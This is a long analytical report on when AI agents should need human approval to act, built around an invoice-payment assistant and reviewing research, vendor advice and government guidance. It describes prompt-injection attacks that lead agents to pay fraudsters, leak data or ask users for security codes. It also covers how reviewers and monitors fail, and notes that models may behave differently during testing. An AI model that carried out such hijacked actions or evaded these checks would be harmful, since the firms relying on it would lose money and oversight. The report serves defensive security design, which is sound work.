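Few firms can estimate the chance of fraud, so practical guides use simpler criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five: whether the action is reversible, whether it affects outside systems or other people, how confident the agent is about what the user wants, how much the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in that context. Reversibility, reach and cost are rough measures of the loss, and confidence and novelty of the chance that something is wrong.

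A model's confidence is a poor guide under attack, because a hijacked model may attribute the attacker's instruction to the user with high confidence. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from staff of Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that high-impact actions should go to a person whatever the confidence score, and that low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high.

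Reversibility can also be a misleading test of whether an action needs approval. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* treats reading files and searching the web as reversible actions that generally need no approval. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that although reading changes nothing, a firm cannot always undo a disclosure. Even a web search can send private data to an attacker.

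*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) turns such criteria into a procedure. The harness first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person, including any that nobody foresaw. The stricter guidance in Help Net Security's report would have the harness refuse any tool call that no rule allows. This reduces the number of approval requests and gives an attacker fewer chances to persuade a reviewer, but it also blocks legitimate work that nobody anticipated.

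### Limits that make approval unnecessary

A firm can often limit the possible loss from an action enough that asking a person to approve it is no longer worthwhile. OpenAI suggests looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something independent has to make another decision.

Least privilege is the most direct way to reduce that effect. It means giving a program only the permissions its current task requires. The invoice assistant needs to read supplier records but not edit them. Without permission to edit, it cannot replace the account number, however persuasive the attacker's paragraph is, and the bookkeeper never has to judge a prompt. OpenAI also recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for one task, so that an agent hijacked later cannot use permissions left over from earlier work.

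Permissions should depend on the task as well as the tool. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A limit on payment size would not catch this, so the agent needs a rule that a person must approve new commitments.

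Someone has to work out these permissions for each task, and an agent will stop if it needs one it doesn't have. This is one reason people grant too many at the start.

When an agent needs freedom to experiment, a sandbox limits the damage it can do. The sandbox should restrict both file access and network connections. Otherwise, the agent could alter programs that run outside the sandbox or upload any file it can read. A programming agent in a good sandbox can run thousands of commands without asking for approval, but a sandbox can't contain the invoice assistant's payments because they have to take effect outside it.

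Making actions reversible has a similar effect. Suppose the firm holds payments until the evening, and its daily reconciliation prevents four-fifths of fraud losses. The average loss per fraud falls from $50,000 to $10,000, and a reviewer who catches 17% saves $0.17 per prompt, less than the $0.50 the review costs. If the firm instead capped the loss from each fraud at $2,000, the saving would be about three cents per prompt. The cap has to apply to the day's total, or the attacker will split the payment.

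### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than alone. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in that content that makes the agent collect the data and send it away.

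A single tool can let an agent read untrusted text, access private data, and send that data out. Willison describes a connection to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that let an agent read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes. An email tool can do the same. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises users who connect their own tools to avoid this combination of abilities entirely.

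The trifecta describes the theft of data. The invoice fraud is different, because the attacker wants a payment and does not need any private data to leave the firm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover such actions. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
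- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (such as a record or an account balance) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". For example, a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's details should ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms freely if it runs in a sandbox without the user's accounts.

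The rule is easy to apply, but following it does not make an agent safe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads strangers' text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm without access to anything private, such as by submitting false information through a public form. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that designs that follow it can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

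### Approvals for the invoice assistant

The invoice assistant has all three properties. It reads suppliers' messages, has access to the accounts and the bank, and can edit records and make payments.

Meta suggests that an email agent could avoid untrustworthy input by reading only messages from trusted senders. This would not stop the invoice fraud, because the attacker is writing from the real supplier's mailbox. Removing access to the accounts would make the assistant useless. The firm could start a new session for payments, but the assistant would bring the attack into that session if it copied the account number from the supplier's message.

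That leaves restricting what the assistant can change. Meta would allow an email agent to write to trusted recipients without approval, and the equivalent here is to pay accounts that are already on file. The firm could then divide the work as follows:

| Action | Limit enforced by software | Does it wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to orders | Access to the invoice mailbox and order records only | No |
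| Pay an account already on file | Amount must match the order; daily cap; held until evening | No |
| Pay an amount that does not match the order | Payment blocked | Yes |
| Change a supplier's account number | Assistant can only propose the change | Yes, with a phone call to the supplier |
| Change a supplier's phone number or email address | Assistant can only propose the change | Yes, with a check through the old contact details |
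| Sign or renew a contract | Outside the assistant's task | Yes |

A batch of forty ordinary invoices might then produce one or two approval prompts instead of a few hundred, and the bookkeeper would have time to deal with each. This arrangement relies on correct order records and on the firm's bank enforcing the cap. It doesn't detect a fraudulent invoice that matches a fraudulent order.

### Reviewers who face repeated requests

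A hijacked agent can ask again after a refusal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulates an agent with 12 tools and 13 tasks, including a worst case in which the attacker fully controls the model, which tries every available attack. The paper scores each attack from 0 to 10 by the worst action the agent carried out. Writing a file scored 3, changing a system's configuration scored 9, and sending out confidential data scored 10. A score of 8 or more counted as severe.

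| Protection | Mean harm | Attacks with a severe action | Requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Human approval without a policy check | 10.00 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Strict policy check alone | 0.69 | 0% | 0 |
| Policy check, with approval for high-severity tools | 0.69 | 0% | 0.31 |
| Policy check, with approval also triggered by untrusted data | 0.26 | 0% | 0.57 |

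The policy check was deterministic and allowed only what the task required. Without it, human approval failed completely, mostly because the chance of missing at least one harmful request grows with each attempt. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests and never tires still has about a 93% chance of letting through at least one in 25.

Asking a reviewer to approve the use of high-severity tools prevented no harm, because the policy check had already blocked every severe action. The requests only took up the reviewer's time on ordinary tasks. The remaining attacks used permitted actions with harmful content, such as a false report or a phishing link in an email that the agent was allowed to send. Fixed rules cannot detect harmful content like this. Review helped when the simulated system also requested approval for less severe actions after the agent had read untrusted data. The system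 used taint tracking to detect when this had happened.

Human review also reduced harm when the policy was incomplete. When each policy rule had only an 80% chance of being present, mean harm was 1.62 with the policy check alone and 0.80 with human review added. Few firms will write a complete policy on the first attempt, so this test may be closer to real conditions than those in the table.

It also helped to cap the number of requests in an episode, after which the harness refused any more without asking. Without a policy check, a cap of one reduced mean harm from 10.00 to 2.25, and a cap of two reduced it to 4.40. With the policy check, a cap of one reduced it from 0.24 to 0.04 in a separate run. An attacker could deliberately use up the cap so that legitimate requests fail, but a delayed payment is usually much better than a theft.

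The 0.26 figure is not a forecast, because Aljumaily and colleagues assumed how the reviewer would behave rather than measuring it. Their simulated reviewer starts by catching 90% of harmful requests and gets worse as the workload grows and attempts accumulate. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, even a single harmful request would usually succeed, so a cap of one request would protect the firm far less than the simulation suggests.

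The policy check has better support because the researchers also ran it with two small open models. Those models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, and the strict check let through 1.3% and 7.7%. But the check's rules matched the researchers' own definition of what each task allowed, so it was bound to do well. A firm that misjudges what a task requires will get worse results.

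### Permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result

Judging each action separately fails when the harm comes from a combination of actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a report built from raw invoice rows, although the user had allowed only totals.

The invoice assistant has a similar weakness. An attacker could first get it to update a supplier's phone number, which seems too trivial to check, and later send a message requesting a change of bank account. When the bookkeeper calls the number on file to verify the request, the attacker answers and confirms it. The expected-loss rule should therefore count the fraud that the new phone number makes possible, which is why changes to contact details wait for a person in the table above.

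Hossain and colleagues propose asking people to approve consequences instead of individual calls. Their approval prompt quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient from the harness's own records. It then states the combined effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and links to the steps behind it. The person decides whether that breaks the restriction.

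To write that statement, the software has to track where each file came from. In tests on 80 violations that built up over several steps, the full monitor detected 69. It detected 48 without the links between files and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. A version that warned about sensitive actions in general, without checking them against the user's restriction, detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A firm therefore can't replace the user's instructions with a generic list of risky actions.

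The monitor detected 60 of the 80 when the researchers used attacks adapted to it, and 51 when its records were incomplete. Where evidence was missing, it returned "unknown". Blocking every unknown action under incomplete records reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person with a note of what is missing, which seems a better use of attention than asking about actions the software can already judge. However, for violations that depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the new prompt, the same number as with an ordinary log.

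### Whether a good record can justify autonomy

A popular proposal is to require many approvals at first and fewer as the agent proves reliable. OpenAI gives companies similar advice, but emphasises evidence that the limits on the agent are effective.

A good record is useful evidence about ordinary errors, but it takes a long time to build. Lonkar calculates that showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or more than 14 years of invoices for a firm that pays forty a week. Invoices from the same supplier also tend to look alike, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

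A clean record is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the assistant may not have faced any. If one invoice in 100,000 carried an attack, an assistant that obeyed every attack it read would still have a 74% chance of handling 30,000 invoices without an incident. If a criminal then began sending such messages every week, the firm would lose money every week, and it could not have predicted this from the assistant's record.

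The record may also include attacks that nobody noticed, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary payment. And the record reflects the model, tools and permissions in place at the time, so it may no longer apply if the vendor updates the model or the firm connects a new tool.

A good record can therefore justify dropping approvals that exist to catch ordinary mistakes, such as misread amounts, as long as the work stays much the same. Dropping an approval that exists to stop an attacker requires different evidence. The firm could commission adaptive attacks on its own set-up, but a limit that holds whatever the model does would be better evidence. If the firm tries to pay an account that is not on file and the bank refuses, the firm knows that the bank would also refuse such a payment from a hijacked assistant. It can then stop asking the bookkeeper to approve routine payments,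 but changes to the accounts on file still need a check that the attacker cannot influence.

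## What government guidance says

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which supports most of the limits suggested for the invoice assistant. The agencies recommend narrow permissions, fixed rules and a person's approval for the most serious actions. They also write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would rule out many of the jobs vendors sell agents for.

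This advice is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover only certain uses of AI and will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. American agencies have also published voluntary documents, one of which warns firms not to rely too heavily on human approval.

### Low-risk tasks and high-impact actions

The six agencies wrote their guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. They advise never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, because dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

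The agencies do not define "low-risk". They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which are roughly the quantities in the expected-loss rule. Two firms could rate the same agent differently, and a firm keen to use an agent has a reason to choose the lower rating.

Rules about high-impact actions matter even for agents given low-risk tasks, because a routine task can lead to a damaging action. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a firm gives an agent write access to most of the file system to install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, and the firm loses evidence it would need to investigate a break-in. The agencies want designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work can't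 move on to riskier work by itself.

### When the agencies want a person to approve

The main recommendations on approval are:

- Agents should not carry out high-impact actions "without prior human approval".
- A person should review actions where mistakes are costly, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records". Network egress means traffic leaving the organisation's network.
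- Requests to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed and approved them.
- Decisions about when to require approval should be "determined by system designers or operators, not delegated to the agentic AI system".
- Several agents should agree before an action with moderate stakes. For high stakes, a person should approve it as well.
- In uncertain situations, an agent should stop by default and refer the matter to a person.

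The advice on network egress is hard to follow literally. An agent that browses the web sends out a request for every page it opens, so a person who had to approve each one could face hundreds of prompts a day. Two of the six agencies, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), later recommended a more practical control. With the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. It advises them to limit agents to a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, and to send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. A person can then approve the list once. (The title uses "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident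 Response Practices* explains, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for AI.)

Agreement among agents may be a weaker check than it seems. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) analyses the contest in which attackers hijacked all 13 models. CAISI found that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. If a firm adds a second agent that runs on a cheaper, less resistant model and reads the same email, an attack that fools the first agent will probably fool the second. The second agent is more useful if it never reads the email and checks only the proposed action.

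The agencies also recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages. They advise organisations to start with clearly defined low-risk tasks, evaluate the agent continuously, and use the results to decide when to expand or reduce its access, but they don't specify what result would justify more access. They also warn that evaluations of agent security can miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible", and that models may behave differently during testing. An organisation that follows the advice would therefore expand an agent's powers based on tests the agencies consider unreliable. Starting small is still sensible because it limits the damage while staff learn what the agent does, but staged autonomy gives little protection against an attacker who waits until the agent has more access.

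### Speed, efficiency and tired reviewers

The agencies accept that organisations will have to give up some of the benefits of agents for security. They advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and evaluation methods mature. They call human oversight a prerequisite for using agents, along with strong governance, explicit accountability and rigorous monitoring.

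They also acknowledge that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability", and that logs can be so long and repetitive that people struggle to find what matters. They recommend addressing this partly with more automation: software that detects unusual behaviour and pauses the agent, several independent monitors that check one another, and limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

The agencies do not apply the same reasoning to approvals. They do not discuss approval fatigue, how many requests one person can review properly, or what to do when reviewers start approving everything. This is a serious gap, given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands late in a session. The agencies' closest recommendation is to test regularly whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, including "human-in-the-loop processes". A firm could reasonably take this to include testing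 the approvers with fake requests.

The gap matters less to an organisation that follows all the advice. An agent with narrow permissions and a low-risk task should rarely propose anything high-impact, so its reviewers would see few approval requests. The danger is that a firm gives an agent broad access and adopts only the advice on human approval, because that is the easiest part to add to an existing product. It would then depend on tired reviewers to stop actions the agent should never have been able to propose.

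### Whether an automated reviewer may decide

Three and a half months after the agencies published their advice, Anthropic made automated review the default for many new Claude Code sessions. The rule that designers or operators decide when approval is needed can be read as either allowing this default or ruling it out.

On a permissive reading, the guidance allows Anthropic's automated reviewer. People at Anthropic decided which actions go to the reviewer, wrote its default rules, and set the number of refusals after which the harness asks a person. Users and administrators can choose another mode, but the agent doing the work decides none of this. The agencies also recommend using "a secondary agent to validate new tasks against policy before execution", and they accept agreement among agents, without a person, for actions with moderate stakes.

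On a stricter reading, a reviewing model built into the product is arguably part of the agentic AI system, which the agencies define as one or more agents that rely on an AI model, together with their tools, data and memory. Designers wrote the reviewing model's instructions, but the model applies them to each action and so determines whether the action goes ahead without anyone seeing it. If the rule is meant to keep a manipulated model from exempting its own actions from approval, a second model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

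The guidance supports the permissive reading for moderate-stakes actions, since it allows AI agents to approve them. The choice of reading hardly matters for high-impact actions, because the agencies separately require a person to approve those in advance. An automated reviewer that approves a high-impact action on its own violates that requirement, no matter who designed the reviewer.

Anthropic could reply that the user's original request counts as prior approval. That is convincing if the user asked the agent to delete a particular set of records, but much less so if the automated reviewer has to infer consent from a vague instruction, which is how it made most of the mistakes Anthropic examined. A firm can satisfy both readings by using an automated reviewer for routine actions and a fixed rule in the harness that sends every change of payee to a person.

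### NIST on consent fatigue and borrowed identities

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue", a problem the six agencies leave out.

The guidance compares repeated approval requests with an attack on two-step logins. A thief who has someone's password tries to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sends a notification to the victim's phone, until the victim taps "approve" to make the notifications stop. An agent that asks too many questions can teach its user the same habit without any attacker, because clicking "allow" is the quickest way to keep the work moving. Such approvals also undermine accountability, because a log showing that the user approved a payment is poor evidence that the user considered it.

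Fisher and Galluzzo point out a second danger in letting agents question people. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature for requesting more information from the user, which someone could misuse to ask for passwords or other sensitive information. For example, a hijacked invoice assistant might ask the bookkeeper for the bank's one-time security code. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature to request such information.

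One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves before the agent starts. The plan protects the firm only if the harness enforces it.

Most of the NIST article concerns identity, meaning how a computer system knows who is acting and what they may do. Fisher and Galluzzo object to four common practices:

- People give agents their own passwords, so the records cannot show whether the person or the agent acted.
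- Developers give agents access keys that last a long time and work for anyone who obtains them.
- Organisations grant much broader access than the task requires.
- Users run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which lets the agent impersonate them and use all their permissions.

The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system operating it, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. It acknowledges that people will keep running agents locally, and recommends that they use a secure harness or a sandbox. This advice conflicts with the OpenAI researchers' goal of eventually giving agents the same permissions as employees.

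In October, NIST followed up with ten principles, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST calls for minimal, temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, and records that the agent cannot alter. NIST also separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try. It says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of controls, including least privilege and deterministic access decisions. This position is close to the case for relying on design. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it plans to publish a practical guide with worked examples.

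Attackers can still hijack an agent that has its own identity. Better identity controls would make the invoice fraud easier to trace, but only narrower permissions or an outside check would prevent it.

### Disagreement among officials

American officials disagree on how much human involvement is realistic. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports on an October 2026 conference where Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued that a person always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could still keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks. Rojas preferred to let tools with restricted privileges do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring.

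"I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," Rojas said, because current models are not mature enough without strong controls. Both officials could accept a system in which an agent with few privileges works alone and a person approves the rare serious action. They would disagree about an agent that takes many consequential actions a day, the case in which approval fatigue is worst.

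### Whether officials expect a fix

The six agencies describe prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and none promises that developers will solve it. They recommend filters and a clear ranking of instructions, but say that input controls can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, had already published David C's argument that a complete fix may never come. In the joint guidance, the agencies are slightly more hopeful, presenting their caution as necessary until practices and standards mature.

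CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 and updated that December, traces hijacking to the lack of separation between trusted instructions and outside data. CAISI calls hijacking "a persistent challenge" and notes that some defences are available but stronger ones are needed.

The article also describes an early demonstration of why fixed tests mislead. CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024 that was then among the most resistant. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on one set of office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel agency and messaging service, although the testers had not designed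 them for those settings.

CAISI also looked at five malicious goals separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. On average, attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25. The increase was fairly small for that many attempts because the agent resisted some goals much more consistently than others. CAISI advises testers to report each goal separately, because a low success rate for mass data theft can matter more than a high one for a harmless email.

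These percentages are out of date as a measure of risk because the best models are now much harder to hijack, but the advice on testing is less dated. CAISI also found in the later competition that more capable models were not always harder to hijack, so the model that does a firm's accounts best may not be the safest.

American work on standards is still at an early stage. In January, CAISI requested information about agent security, mentioning least privilege, ranked instructions and safer agent designs among the measures already in use (Federal Register, 2026). In February, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) set out a plan for voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. NIST emphasizes wide and confident adoption of agents, while the six agencies advise keeping them to low-risk tasks.

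### When a hijacking counts as an incident

The October document by NIST, NSA and CISA covers what to do when an agent gets out of control. It introduces the term "control incident" for when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's policies or security measures. Its examples include unauthorised payments. It advises organisations to make sure they can stop an agent quickly, and to keep evidence, check that the agent is contained before restarting it, and notify the government.

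A footnote excludes incidents caused primarily by prompt injection from the definition of a control incident. The three agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's planted text, because somebody directed the agent to take it. If the invoice assistant pays a thief after reading a malicious paragraph, the firm has suffered a cyber attack but probably not a control incident. It could be a control incident if the assistant breaks its payment rules without being prompted this way.

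Distinguishing an agent that misbehaves by itself from one that follows an attacker's instructions is useful for research, because the two need different remedies. The distinction is harder to apply during an incident, because the firm's log may show the same edit and payment in both cases, and staff will not know the cause until they find the injected message. A firm should therefore collect the same evidence for both, including everything the agent read before it acted.

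### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the main binding rule on human oversight in this comparison, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

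The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is more than the six agencies offer on the subject, but awareness alone is weak protection, as Li and colleagues' experiment with a general disclaimer showed. The Act also requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary skills (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

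Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a provider could comply by providing live monitoring, a way to override results and a stop button, if these suit the risk.

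The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, a date that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new timetable:

- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
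- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This could matter a great deal for agents because vendors often replace the underlying model. If a new model does not count as a significant change, an agent first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years.

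Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a recruiter who uses AI to screen CVs must be able to understand and overrule its choices. But if a hidden line in a CV makes the software approve a candidate, a recruiter who sees only the list of approved candidates won't see anything wrong. Article 15 is more directly relevant, because it requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes. The measures only have to be appropriate to the risk, so a provider could comply without having solved prompt injection.

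### Singapore's framework and the main differences

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data before deployment, and to define significant checkpoints that require human approval. It shares the six agencies' main recommendation but also warns about automation bias, which they omit.

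| Document | Binding? | Addressed to | What people should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Approve high-impact actions beforehand; monitor and interrupt |
| Identity articles, NIST | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Step in as stakes rise, without constant prompts |
| Incident practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Mainly those training or testing capable agents | Detect, stop and report uninstructed actions |
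| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Understand, override and stop the system |
| Singapore's framework | No | Organisations that deploy agents | Approve at significant checkpoints |

### The invoice assistant under the guidance

A strict reading of the six agencies' advice would stop the firm from letting an agent pay invoices at all, because supplier bank details are sensitive and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. The agent could perhaps match invoices to orders and list the ones for the bookkeeper to pay.

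A more flexible reading would judge the task's risk after the firm has limited what the assistant can do. With strict limits on its payments, the assistant poses much less risk than it would with full access to the bank. The agencies' advice on staged adoption partly supports this reading, since that advice would make little sense if agents could never progress beyond the simplest work. The firm could begin by letting the assistant read and match invoices, then have it draft payments for the bookkeeper to release, and only later let it make routine payments itself.

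On either reading, a person would have to approve a change to a supplier's account number. The agencies don't specify how that person should check it. If the bookkeeper just reads the request and clicks "approve", the firm has complied with the approval rule and may still lose the money. The agencies also recommend confirming critical information "against multiple sources", which is more useful here because a phone call to the supplier provides a second source.

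Under NIST's advice, the assistant would log in to the bank and the accounting system with its own identity. It would have no permission to edit supplier records, and its access would expire after each batch of payments.

Article 14 would probably require nothing of the firm, even after December 2027, because paying suppliers is not among the uses that Legal 500 lists. If the firm also used an agent to screen job applicants, the Act would require human oversight of that agent, but the firm would still decide how much oversight to give the agent with access to its bank account.
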